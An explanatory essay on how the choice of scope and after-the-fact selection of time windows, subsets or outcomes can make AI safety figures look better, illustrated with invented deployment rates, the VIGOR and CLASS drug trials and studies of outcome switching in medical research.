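# How the choice of scope can flatter AI safety reports

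## How a safety figure depends on what is counted

In an AI safety report, the developer or operator of an AI system publishes evidence that the system is safe enough. The usual form is the system card, which a developer releases with a new model. It contains test results, a description of the safeguards and a list of known limits. Some companies call it a model card or model report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological danger, describes it as the most widely adopted format. Some developers also publish risk reports, which assess the danger from their systems more generally.

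Developers write most of these documents about their own products, sometimes drawing on tests by outside evaluators or government institutes. The documents have several kinds of readers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) list users, policymakers, investors and insurers among those who need to verify that promised safeguards exist. They add that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) ask what companies should publish, for whom, and which decisions it might inform. An insurer pricing a policy for a coding assistant and a parent choosing a chatbot need different figures from the same company.

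Developers also have an interest in good results. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) warns that even a technically rigorous evaluation can mislead when reported selectively. Companies do not yet make structured, standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*), so outsiders can do little to check. A reader of a safety figure therefore depends heavily on what its writer decided to count.

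### Events, exposure and four choices

A safety rate is the number of harmful events divided by an exposure. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur", which may be measured in miles, users, conversations or test runs. A raw total of incidents means little without it, because the total depends on how readily people report incidents, how widely they use the system and how often each use does harm. If a chatbot's incidents double while its users triple, the rate per user has fallen by a third. Mengesha and colleagues separate these factors by putting every question in the same form: among a stated group with a stated opportunity for harm, how many events of a stated kind occur in a stated period?

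Outsiders rarely know the exposure, so they use stand-ins. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses miles driven for autonomous cars and, for deepfakes, an estimate based on the popularity of open-source projects on GitHub. The operator usually has much better data. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) do not think this makes an operator's own analysis invalid, since often nobody else could do it. But they want the operator to be open about its definitions and assumptions.

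Four choices fix both the events and the exposure. Together they make up the scope of a figure.

- The system boundary settles what counts as the system: a developer can test a model alone, or the same model behind filters that block dangerous answers.
- The time window is the period, or the number of attempts, over which someone counts events: a tester can give a model one chance to refuse a dangerous request, or a hundred.
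- The deployment slice is the part of real use that a figure covers: a company can count harmful events in its consumer chat product and leave out its own engineers' use of the model.
- The evaluation subset is the set of tests, test items or model versions whose results appear, out of all that the developer ran: a developer with results from twenty tests can print twelve.

The choice of what to count can change a report's conclusion. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that a model can look less dangerous than it is when a developer reports only results with safeguards in place, because users may later find a way round them. Brundage and colleagues call the general mistake of judging a whole system or company from one component an "abstraction error". They also note that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the software and its users change.

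Companies' own use of their models poses a particular difficulty for the deployment slice. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) observe that developers increasingly rely on highly capable models for their own AI research, with limited outside oversight and no standard procedure for reporting on it. Mismatched slices also appear in work by people with no product to defend. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) found that AI use was rising faster than incidents, but acknowledged that its index of use consisted mostly of consumer figures, while its main subject was business use and AI agents.

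### An invented deployment

Suppose a company offers the same model in chat sessions, where it only answers in text, and in agent sessions, where it carries out tasks such as running commands or sending emails. Over some period users hold 100 million sessions, 10 million of them agent sessions. The company finds 1,000 harmful events, 900 of them in agent sessions.

| Sessions counted | Harmful events | Exposure | Rate |
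|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 100 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Agent only | 900 | 10 million | 9 in 100,000 |
| Chat only | 100 | 90 million | 1 in 900,000 |

All three rates are correct, but the agent rate is 81 times the chat rate. The overall rate is too low by a factor of nine for a business about to give the agent access to its email, and too high by the same factor for someone who only chats.

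The overall rate can also change when the rates for agent and chat sessions stay the same. If chat sessions double to 180 million in the next period and neither kind of session becomes more or less dangerous, the company will have 900 events from agents and 200 from chat, or 1,100 in 190 million sessions. Its overall rate will fall by 42%, to about 1 in 173,000. If agent sessions double instead, the overall rate will rise by 73%.

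The figure also depends on the unit of exposure. If the average user held ten sessions, the original 1,000 events come to one for every 10,000 users. If the average session contained twenty messages, they come to one in every 2 million messages. Moving the system boundary changes the figure again. If a filter stopped three out of every four harmful outputs and the company counted only those that reached users, the model itself produced 4,000 harmful outputs, or 4 in every 100,000 sessions.

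Lin and colleagues, writing mainly about self-driving cars, treat the conditions of use as part of the claim itself rather than a later qualification. By the same reasoning, "1 in 900,000" is an incomplete claim without the words "chat sessions".

### The best of several noisy figures

So far, the rates have differed because agent sessions were in fact more dangerous. But a choice of scope can flatter a system even when every month and every subset of sessions is equally safe, because some figures will look better than others by chance.

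A rarer kind of event in the same deployment might happen 10 times a month on average, with no trend. If the events occur independently, the monthly counts follow a Poisson distribution, and a typical month is about 3 above or below 10. The lowest of twelve monthly counts will be about 5 on average. A company that reports its best month therefore shows roughly half the true rate, while a critic who picks the worst month shows about 15 events.

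The lowest of several counts is high only if all of them are high, and that becomes less likely with every count one adds. Write P(X ≥ m) for the probability that one month has at least m events. The probability that all of K independent months have at least m events is then P(X ≥ m)^K. Since a count equals the number of thresholds 1, 2, 3 and so on that it reaches, adding up these probabilities gives the expected minimum:

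E[lowest of K months] = P(X ≥ 1)^K + P(X ≥ 2)^K + P(X ≥ 3)^K + …

Each probability is below 1, so each term and the sum shrink as K grows. For a monthly average of 10, the expected minimum is 7.4 with three months to choose from, 6.2 with six, 5.2 with twelve and 4.4 with twenty-four.

The same reasoning works in the other direction for scores where higher is better. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) proves that the best of several scores is higher on average than a typical one if the scores contain any noise. As a test, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model in a public ranking. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them.

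The noisier the figures, the further the best one can be from the true value. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, prove that with M independent, unbiased figures, the average error of the best one is at most √((M − 1)/(2M)) × √V, where V is the sum of the figures' variances. A Poisson count with an average of 10 has a variance of 10, so V is 120 for the twelve months and the limit is 7.4 events. The actual gap is 10 − 5.2 = 4.8 events, about two-thirds of the limit.

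Viakhirev and colleagues also measured the effect on real tests. They ran one language model in eight configurations on MMLU-Pro, a broad question-and-answer benchmark, and repeatedly picked the configuration with the highest score on a small sample of questions. When each configuration answered its own 8 questions, the winning score exceeded the true accuracy of the best configuration by an average of 18.9 percentage points. When all eight answered the same 64 questions, the excess was 3.1 points. The excess shrank partly because each score was based on a larger sample, and partly because the questions were shared, so a lucky draw of easy ones helped every configuration. Longer time windows also help by providing a larger sample. The best of four quarters in the invented deployment would show about 24 events, or 8 a month, which is much closer to the true rate than 5.

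Besides the months, a report's writers can choose the metric and the subset of data. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, include both choices in a practice they compare to fishing dozens of times and showing only the largest catch. If a single analysis has a 2% chance of giving a convincing result when there is no real effect, the chance that at least one of twenty independent analyses does so is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%.

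A low figure is more likely to last if it comes from a part of the system that really is safer than if it comes from a lucky month. The chat-only rate of 1 in 900,000 is accurate for chat and should hold next year if nothing changes. The best month's count of 5 events was due to luck, and the count will most likely return to around 10 next month.

### Narrow, undisclosed and after-the-fact scope

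Readers who discover that a figure leaves something out tend to suspect concealment. This suspicion is sometimes fair, but it conflates three things that should be considered separately.

A narrow scope covers only part of a system's use or of its tests. If a company writes "One harmful event in 900,000 chat sessions; we did not count agent sessions", the scope is narrow, but readers can use the figure safely because they know what was left out. If the company writes only "one in 900,000 sessions", the scope is undisclosed, and readers cannot tell which part the figure covers. A broad figure can also have an undisclosed scope. Someone who reads "one in 100,000 sessions" cannot tell that a tenth of the sessions account for nine-tenths of the harm. An after-the-fact scope is one the writer chose after seeing the results, for example by calculating all twelve monthly counts and then printing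 the lowest.

Any of these can occur without the others. A company may decide a year ahead to count only chat sessions and then forget to say so. Or it may look through the whole year, pick March because it had the lowest count, and label the figure "March". The label is accurate, but anyone who takes March as typical will be wrong by a factor of about two. To correct for that, the reader needs to know when the company chose March and how many months it had looked at, and preferably the other eleven counts. Medical researchers call a similar problem outcome switching, and their main remedy is preregistration, a dated plan filed before they see any results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls preregistration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation".

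A choice made after the fact can be deliberate or unintentional. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes an opportunistic researcher who tries one reasonable analysis after another and reports only the one that worked. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) says that people can search through possible settings "intentionally or inadvertently" until the result they want appears. An engineer may also change the definition for a good reason, such as finding halfway through the year that the logging software recorded some events twice. The motive matters for judging the company, but the lowest of twelve months averages 5 either way.

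Most evaluation reports seem to disclose their scope only partly. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully they described various parts of the work, from 0 for nothing to 2 for a comprehensive account. The reports averaged 1.25 for the object and purpose of the evaluation, but only 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources. The scores measure how complete the descriptions are, so a low score does not imply that the testing was poor.

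### Reasons for a narrow scope

Companies often have good reasons for leaving things out of their counts, including privacy. A company that has promised its business customers not to read their sessions cannot count the harmful events in them, and one that deletes old conversations cannot later classify them under a new definition.

Security is another reason to withhold information. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guidance post from Canada's industry department, favours openness by default but advises evaluators to withhold detailed methods for getting round safeguards and test questions about building weapons. It also recommends withholding a large share of ordinary test questions, since developers may otherwise train later models on them and the test would lose its value. Charnock and colleagues add that details of a company's internal use could expose trade secrets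 or help an attacker evade its monitoring.

The resources needed for testing also limit scope. Charnock and colleagues concede that two demanding benchmarks of AI research and software work, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, are hard to run reliably and need a lot of computing power. They suggest that developers report scores for internal models at each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. For very rare harms, the amount of testing needed can be prohibitive. Lin and colleagues cite an estimate that it takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving to show a difference in severe crashes.

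A fair comparison between two products can require a narrower figure, because it has to cover only what they share. Against a rival that offers only chat, the right figure for the invented deployment is 1 in 900,000. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) complain in *Model cards...collect 'em all?* that AI companies often test different things, and that even on the same benchmark they may use different versions, tools or settings. ISED favours more uniform reporting for this reason, though it warns that very rigid formats may encourage gaming.

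Most of these reasons justify leaving something out, but not keeping quiet about it. A company can write "we did not count agent sessions" without exposing any conversations. Some cases are harder. Charnock and colleagues accept that the share of computing power a developer devotes to internal use may reveal its strategy, and they propose giving the public a rough summary and regulators or trusted third parties the details.

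## Two arthritis drug trials and their cut-off dates

In the autumn of 2000, two leading medical journals each published a large trial of a new painkiller for arthritis. Both articles reported that the new drug was easier on the stomach than older ones, and neither disclosed that it left out events from the later part of the trial.

Older painkillers such as ibuprofen, naproxen and diclofenac block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. COX-2 helps produce pain and inflammation, while COX-1 helps maintain the stomach lining and lets blood platelets clump together. By one estimate, stomach and gut damage from these drugs killed 16,500 Americans a year. Drug companies therefore developed painkillers that block only COX-2. Researchers already recognised that patients might have more heart attacks and strokes on the new drugs than on the older ones, because the new drugs do not stop platelets clumping.

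### Heart attacks in VIGOR

Merck, which sold rofecoxib as Vioxx, sponsored the VIGOR trial to show that the drug harmed the stomach less than naproxen. In *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (2000), Bombardier, Laine and colleagues reported randomly assigning 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to one drug or the other and following them for a median of nine months. A committee that did not know which drug each patient took confirmed ulcers, bleeding or similar stomach events in 56 patients on rofecoxib and 121 on naproxen.

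Merck first planned to end the trial after 95 confirmed stomach events, according to Li's *Statistical Reviewer Briefing Document for the Advisory Committee*, a review for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA was more interested in severe events, such as perforated ulcers, so Merck amended the protocol to require at least 120 events, at least 40 of them severe. Li saw no need for a statistical penalty because the interim results had not prompted the change.

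Merck's *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2001) gives 10 February 2000 as the cut-off for counting heart attacks and other clotting events. The cut-off for stomach events came a month later, according to CMAJ (2006), the Canadian Medical Association's journal. In an interview for Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* (2006), Thomas Schnitzer, one of the trial's authors, remembered a gap of "two weeks or so". After 10 February, doctors in the trial reported possible clotting events in 11 more patients, and independent reviewers confirmed five of these. Three were heart attacks, all in patients on rofecoxib.

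The article gave heart attacks only as percentages, at 0.4% on rofecoxib and 0.1% on naproxen. Five years later the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published it, printed the number of heart attacks in a formal warning to readers, *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005). The table shows their figures, with the middle row obtained by subtraction. A person-year is one patient in the trial for one year.

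| Period | Heart attacks on rofecoxib | Heart attacks on naproxen | Person-years on each drug | Relative risk on rofecoxib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 February 2000 | 17 | 4 | about 2,315 | 4.25 |
| Left out of the article | 3 | 0 | about 383 | – |
| Whole trial | 20 | 4 | about 2,700 | 5.00 |

Counting the whole trial raises the relative risk from 4.25 to 5, a small change given how uncertain both figures are. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 17.4 for the shorter window and from 1.7 to 20.1 for the whole trial. Heart attacks were also not unusually frequent in the weeks that the shorter window leaves out. At the earlier rates, one would expect 2.8 on rofecoxib and 0.7 on naproxen, and 3 and 0 occurred. These figures support Schnitzer's argument that four times the risk and five times the risk are "essentially the same risk".

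The unequal windows matter more when a doctor weighs benefit against harm. Rofecoxib patients had 21 fewer severe stomach events than naproxen patients (16 against 37). They had 13 more heart attacks in the article's data, and 16 more over the whole trial. Comparing 21 with 13 unfairly favours rofecoxib, because stomach events were counted for longer than heart attacks.

The cut-off also affected a reassuring passage about patients at lower risk. Bombardier and colleagues noted that 4% of the patients had a history, such as an earlier heart attack, for which the FDA recommended aspirin, but were not taking it. These patients had 38% of the heart attacks, and among everyone else the difference between the drugs was not statistically significant. All three missing heart attacks were in this larger group, and including them changes the count from 9 against 4 to 12 against 4. If the drugs were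 equally risky, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 9 to 4 about 27% of the time, and 12 to 4 about 8% of the time, which is still above the usual 5% threshold. But when Li counted all confirmed clotting events over the whole trial, the same group had 1.89 times the risk on rofecoxib, and the difference was significant. The reassurance therefore depended more on counting only heart attacks than on the cut-off date.

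It is harder to tell whether the cut-off hid a risk that grew with time. The trial enrolled patients between January and July 1999, so everyone still taking part on 10 February 2000 had been in it for at least six months. Berman (2021), in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*, reads a graph of the trial's data as showing a sharper rise on rofecoxib from the eighth month. Merck reported that the relative risk of clotting events stayed constant. The three heart attacks that the cut-off excluded are too few to show which is right.

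The wording probably did more than the cut-off to make the heart risk look smaller. For stomach events, the rofecoxib paper gave the risk on rofecoxib relative to naproxen. For heart attacks, as Berman points out, it reversed the ratio, so a roughly fivefold increase on rofecoxib became a relative risk of 0.2 on naproxen. The paper also suggested that naproxen protected the heart. For that to explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent about 80% of heart attacks, leaving 4 instead of 20. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004), which pooled later evidence, put the reduction at about 14%. Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, citing an increased risk of heart attacks.

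### Whether Merck set the date in advance

The journal's editors had known about the three extra heart attacks since 2001, when the FDA published updated data, but assumed that the authors had learned of them too late to include them. Then lawsuits over Vioxx brought out a Merck memo dated 5 July 2000. Curfman and colleagues report that it showed at least two authors knew of the heart attacks four and a half months before publication, with two revisions still to come. The editors also found that someone had deleted data on heart and circulatory problems from the manuscript two days before submission. Schnitzer replied that the deleted material was an empty table. The editors asked for a correction, and the authors refused.

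CMAJ quotes Merck's answer that the heart attacks came "after the pre-specified cut-off date". Claire Bombardier, the lead author, told the journal that Merck had chosen an earlier date so that reviewers could assess the heart events before the deadline. She added that journals did not normally print cut-off dates at the time, and that the academic authors had satisfied themselves that Merck chose the earlier date before the three heart attacks occurred.

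This defence is serious, because researchers who could extend a window whenever late events looked interesting could also extend it to dilute a bad result. Schnitzer called sticking to the stopping date a "cardinal rule" of clinical research. Merck had not concealed the events from the regulator either. According to its briefing document, it reported them to the FDA on 13 October 2000, about six weeks before the article appeared.

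A cut-off date can be set before three heart attacks happen but after most of the other 21. According to Bombardier, the board monitoring patients' safety noticed a trend in heart and circulatory events just weeks before the study closed, and she linked Merck's choice of date to that board's recommendations. She and her colleagues had also written in the original article that the study design specified no separate analysis of these events. "Pre-specified" could therefore mean that the date was set before the trial began, or only before its last few weeks, which would be much less reassuring.

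The accounts also disagree about who chose the date. Merck's briefing document names the trial's steering committee, Schnitzer names the safety board, and Bombardier names Merck. All three accounts date from after the heart attacks. A protocol amendment dated before 10 February, like the one that raised the target for stomach events, would show who decided and when, but it would not make the choice a good one. The editors called the cut-off an "untenable feature of trial design" and told Pharmaceutical Executive that authors must report unexpected harms if they matter to patients.

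### Six months of CLASS

In September 2000 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (*JAMA*) published CLASS, a study of celecoxib (sold as Celebrex) funded by the drug's manufacturer, Pharmacia. The article described a single six-month trial comparing celecoxib with ibuprofen and diclofenac. It concluded that patients on celecoxib had a lower combined rate of symptomatic ulcers and ulcer complications (bleeding, perforation or obstruction).

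Jüni, Rutjes and Dieppe explained in *Are selective COX 2 inhibitors superior to traditional non steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs?* (2002) that the original plan was quite different. It was for two trials, one comparing celecoxib with ibuprofen for up to 15 months and the other comparing it with diclofenac for up to 12 months. The main outcome in both was ulcer complications alone. To claim that celecoxib differed from the older drugs, the researchers needed a statistically significant result against both combined and then against each separately.

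The follow-up was long because COX-2 helps ulcers to heal, and the FDA feared that blocking it could lead over time to more complications without warning symptoms. A six-month window leaves out much of the period in which such harm would appear.

| | Published article | Original protocols |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | One trial with three groups | Two separate trials |
| Follow-up | 6 months | Up to 15 and 12 months |
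| Main outcome | Ulcer complications and symptomatic ulcers | Ulcer complications |
| Result | Fewer events on celecoxib | Similar numbers of complications |

Over the full period, the groups had similar numbers of ulcer complications, but almost all those in the second half occurred on celecoxib, so celecoxib must have had fewer at six months. Under an alternative definition of complications that the FDA had planned in advance, the results favoured diclofenac, though not significantly. Using the full period changes the conclusion from an advantage for celecoxib to no demonstrated difference, a much larger change than in VIGOR. The cut-off does not explain the whole change, because the authors had also added symptomatic ulcers to the main outcome.

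Outsiders found the discrepancy in the fuller information held by the FDA. The *Washington Post* reported it in August 2001, and *JAMA* published two letters about it in November. Jüni and colleagues then compared the article with the protocols and the complete results. The researchers already had those results when they submitted the article, but they neither mentioned them there nor reported them to *JAMA*. The protocols established what the researchers had planned, which remained in dispute for VIGOR's heart events. At the time, often only companies and regulators held such documents; public trial registries later made some of this information easier to check.

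The authors defended the six-month window by saying that the pattern of dropouts had distorted the later part of the trial. Suppose ibuprofen causes more stomach pain than celecoxib, and this pain is an early sign of an ulcer complication. The most vulnerable ibuprofen patients will stop treatment early and no longer be counted. The remaining patients will be less prone to complications, so ibuprofen will look safer in later months than it is.

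The mechanism is plausible, and Li considered it for VIGOR, where 9.2% of naproxen patients and 6.6% of rofecoxib patients stopped treatment because of digestive problems. Li concluded that these dropouts might make naproxen look safer than it was, but that experts didn't understand the link between digestive problems and later ulcer events well enough to estimate the effect.

For CLASS, Jüni and colleagues found little support for the argument that dropout biased the later data. Dropouts accumulated gradually, with no jump after six months, and the withdrawal rate in each group stayed roughly constant. They also found no robust evidence that digestive side effects predicted ulcer complications. Even if dropout had biased the later data, the CLASS paper could have reported both results and explained why it relied on the six-month one.

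The six-month result spread widely. Buyers ordered about 30,000 reprints of the article, and sales of celecoxib rose from $2.6 billion in 2000 to $3.1 billion in 2001, though the article may not have caused the increase. In December 2001, four months after the *Washington Post* report, Jüni and colleagues found that most of the 58 doctors at an osteoarthritis workshop in Berne did not know the published trial was seriously biased.

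## Switched outcomes in medical trials and what registration changed

Critics needed protocols held by a regulator to show that CLASS had departed from its plan. A trial registry makes such plans public from the start. It is an online database where researchers describe a trial before they begin it, and each entry is dated.

The main American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, goes back to a 1997 law on trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, say that an entry must include the trial's purpose, design, locations, recruitment status, eligibility rules, and primary and secondary outcomes. The primary outcome is the measure by which the researchers will mainly judge the treatment, such as deaths within a year, and secondary outcomes carry less weight.

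Medical journals added a stronger incentive to register trials. Since 2005, most major journals have required registration for publication, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors. They expect the registry entry to state which outcomes the researchers will measure and when.

### Forms of outcome switching

Outcome switching means reporting different outcomes from the planned ones without saying so. Prieto, Ucci and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, describe a classification with five kinds of change to a primary outcome. Researchers may:

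- leave the planned outcome out of the article
- demote it to a secondary outcome
- promote a secondary outcome in its place
- introduce an outcome that was not in the plan at all
- keep the outcome but report it at a different time, for example after one hour instead of 24.

An outcome can also keep its name while its definition changes. Prieto and colleagues cite a 2018 reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of bleeding. The odds ratio (the odds of bleeding with the treatment divided by the odds without it) ranged from 0.23, a large benefit, to 0.94, almost no benefit, and the p-values ranged from below 0.001 to 0.89. A registry entry that just says "bleeding" is compatible with all eight results, though the reanalysis did not show that anyone had switched definitions in the original trial.

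A changed time point is easy to overlook because the article still reports the outcome named in the plan. Suppose a drug speeds up recovery from an infection that nearly everyone survives. Patients on the drug may be clearly better off on day 7, but by day 15 most people in both groups will have recovered and the difference will have disappeared. A drug that works slowly may show no difference on day 7 and a clear one on day 15. Researchers who have measured the outcome on both days can report whichever result is more favourable.

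More time points also give more chances of a lucky result, as more months or metrics do. With seven independent time points, a useless drug has about a 30% chance of passing the usual 5% threshold at least once. Measurements of the same patients are not independent, so the real chance is lower, but still above 5%.

### COMPare's check of 67 trials

In late 2015 a team based at Oxford began checking new trials for switched outcomes and writing to the journals about each case. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) reports the results for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015.

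For each trial they looked for a protocol dated before the trial began, but found one for only 29. For the others they used the last registry entry from before the start date, going back to archived versions if the researchers had since edited the entry. One person listed the planned outcomes and searched the article and its appendices for them, a second checked the work, and a senior academic then repeated it. Assessing each trial took one to seven hours.

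The team judged the articles by CONSORT, a set of trial-reporting rules endorsed by 585 journals. Under CONSORT, authors should define their planned outcomes fully and report "any changes to trial outcomes after the trial commenced, with reasons". Because CONSORT allows disclosed changes, the team counted any openly declared change as correct reporting, whatever the reason for it.

They found 756 discrepancies in 58 of the 67 articles. Authors had left out 386 planned outcomes, 19 of them primary, and had added 365 new ones without saying they were new. Authors declared only about one in seven of all the outcomes they added. The other five discrepancies were outcomes given the wrong rank, such as a primary outcome presented as secondary.

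| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 6.4 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 8.3 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 4.1 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 8.0 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 2.9 | 20 | 0 |
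| Total | 67 | 74 of 97 | 5.4 | 58 | 23 |

These totals depend on the unit of counting, just as safety rates do. Goldacre and colleagues followed CONSORT and counted each time point as a separate outcome. One *BMJ* trial, which reported symptoms of depression and anxiety at seven time points, accounts for 21 of that journal's 25 undeclared outcomes. Its authors complained that this exaggerated the amount of switching. Their complaint is reasonable for the total of 365, but it matters less for the finding that 58 of 67 articles had some discrepancy.

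The team wrote a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, listing the discrepancies without speculating about motives. Journals published 23 of the letters. The average delay at *The Lancet* was 150 days, although it gives readers two weeks to respond to an article. Only the *BMJ* formally corrected a trial's outcomes, and it did so for one trial. *Annals* corrected a statement about the availability of a protocol.

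The *New England Journal*, whose editors rejected every letter, had the best record on primary outcomes and the fewest undeclared additions. It had also published protocols with most of its trials. It did worse on secondary outcomes, with 214 of the 404 planned ones missing. Its editors told the team that they had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, although the journal was on CONSORT's public list of endorsers.

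Feedback from authors revealed two errors by the checkers among the 756 discrepancies. Editors at the *New England Journal* alleged six more in a single trial of a hepatitis C treatment, and Goldacre and colleagues rejected all six. In one of the six, the plan was to test patients' blood four weeks after treatment ended, but the editors pointed to a result from the fourth week of treatment. The two results can differ because a virus that a drug suppresses can return when the patient stops taking it.

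### The replies of researchers and editors

Twenty research teams replied to the 23 published letters. In a second paper from 2019, also titled *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues sorted the replies by theme. They were a party to the dispute, and some of their labels, such as "diversion" and "rhetoric", are unflattering. But they quote the replies at length, so readers can judge the arguments. They put two of the most common arguments under the heading "Trust the trialist" (a trialist is a researcher who runs trials).

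Some authors answered that they had not meant to mislead anyone. The team behind PATHWAY-2, a trial of drugs for stubborn high blood pressure, pointed out that eight academics with no vested interests had devised the trial. In an interview for Retraction Watch's *Top journals give mixed response to learning published trials didn't proceed as planned* (2016), Goldacre said that he did not think every researcher who switched outcomes was setting out to deceive.

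Reviewers cause some of the additions. Hopewell, Witt and colleagues (2018), in *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, surveyed 258 authors of recent trials. Only eight said that editors or reviewers had asked them to change or clarify the primary outcome, but 94 had been asked for extra analyses. Most complied, often to avoid rejection, and in 72 of the 94 cases the published article did not indicate that the analyses were unplanned. Only 29% of the authors approached took part, so the true proportions may differ.

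Published results can still be unrepresentative when researchers change outcomes for innocent reasons. Prieto and colleagues cite a 2009 study that found changed primary outcomes in 46 of 147 adequately registered trials. The effect of the change was clear in 23 of the 46, and in 19 of those it favoured a statistically significant result. If researchers had changed their outcomes without regard to the results, the split would probably have been more even. The other 23 changes, whose effect was unclear, might have been more balanced.

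The PATHWAY-2 researchers also had a better argument, which was that they had fixed their analysis plan before "unblinding", the point at which researchers learn which patients received which treatment. In a properly blinded trial, nobody can choose an outcome because it favours the drug until they know who took it. Goldacre and colleagues replied that CONSORT requires authors to declare any change made after the trial starts, which is true but does not answer the point about bias. A change before unblinding is much less worrying than one after it, but readers need to know about the change and its date to tell which it was. That was difficult here because the registries and the protocol contained conflicting sets of planned outcomes from similar dates.

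Other authors and editors argued that the switch made no difference to the main result, which is sometimes true. In the hepatitis C trial, the researchers had planned to make the number of patients who stopped treatment because of side effects a primary outcome, but they reported it as secondary. Only one of 624 patients had stopped for this reason, so the change hid no serious problem. But the bleeding example shows that changing a definition can turn a strong result into a null one. Readers can check whether a switch mattered only if the paper includes both the planned result and the one reported in its place.

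Both replies rest on the view that readers should trust researchers to decide what is worth reporting. This view has some merit, because the people who ran a trial know its data best and may discover that their original plan was poor. The editors of *Annals* wrote that pre-specification matters in science but "is not an altar at which to worship". Yet the replies also give reasons for caution. One team said its article had made clear that doctor-diagnosed pneumonia was not a primary outcome, but the article called it the "co-primary outcome". Only eight teams clearly acknowledged a specific discrepancy. Three teams said they should have updated the registry to match the article, which would have changed the plan to fit the results.

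Several authors and editors blamed lack of space. One *Lancet* team said that word limits had kept it from fully describing two of its three planned primary outcomes. The same article reported 16 outcomes that were not in the plan.

### Rates in other studies

Prieto and colleagues cite a 2023 review of 89 articles which estimated that about a third of studies have a discrepancy in a primary outcome, close to the 2009 figure of 46 in 147. *Outcome Discrepancies and Selective Reporting* (2015) found a lower share in five leading journals, with changes in 25 of 137 trials.

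The rate of switching was higher during the pandemic. In *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials*, Kapp, Esmail and colleagues (2022) could compare registered and published primary outcomes for 212 drug trials, and the outcomes differed in 104. Researchers had replaced the primary outcomes completely in 39 trials. In another 21, they had kept the same variable but changed the time frame or metric, for example by reporting patients' condition on day 15 instead of day 7. Kapp and colleagues suggest that some plans had to change because doctors were learning about the disease so quickly. That would be a good reason to switch, but only 16 of the 104 reports disclosed the change.

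Studies differ widely in how often timing is the problem. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome and Reported Intervention Effect* (2019) found timing changes in 17 of the 130 trials with changed outcomes. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* (2024), which covered trials in digestive and liver medicine, found them in 32 of 76, more than any other kind of change.

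A discrepancy does not prove bias, and at least one review found little of it. Prieto and colleagues describe a study of 600 trials in which reviewers could find a registry entry or protocol for only 123. The reviewers judged 110 of those to have no risk of bias from selective reporting of the primary outcome, and six to have a high risk. Researchers whose plans can be found may be unusually careful, so the result may not hold for the other 477 trials.

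### Heart trials before and after registration

If registration prevents researchers from choosing a favourable outcome afterwards, fewer trials should report success once it becomes standard. Kaplan and Irvin looked for such a fall among trials funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency. They included trials with direct costs above $500,000 a year that tested drugs or dietary supplements for heart and circulatory disease. Trials of that size rarely go unpublished, so failures are less likely to be missing from the count.

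| Result for the primary outcome | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 | 2 |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 25 |

The share of trials with a significant benefit fell from 57% to 8%. None of the earlier trials had been registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and all of the later ones had. Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to make those measures the primary outcomes, about half of the later trials could have reported success, not far below the earlier rate. This shows that the opportunity to switch outcomes existed, but not that researchers in the earlier trials took it. However, seven of the 30 earlier articles did not specify a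 primary outcome at all.

Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall. Tougher comparisons do not explain it, since about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods, and industry involvement did not seem to explain it either. Other explanations remain open. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add any benefit. NHLBI was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones.

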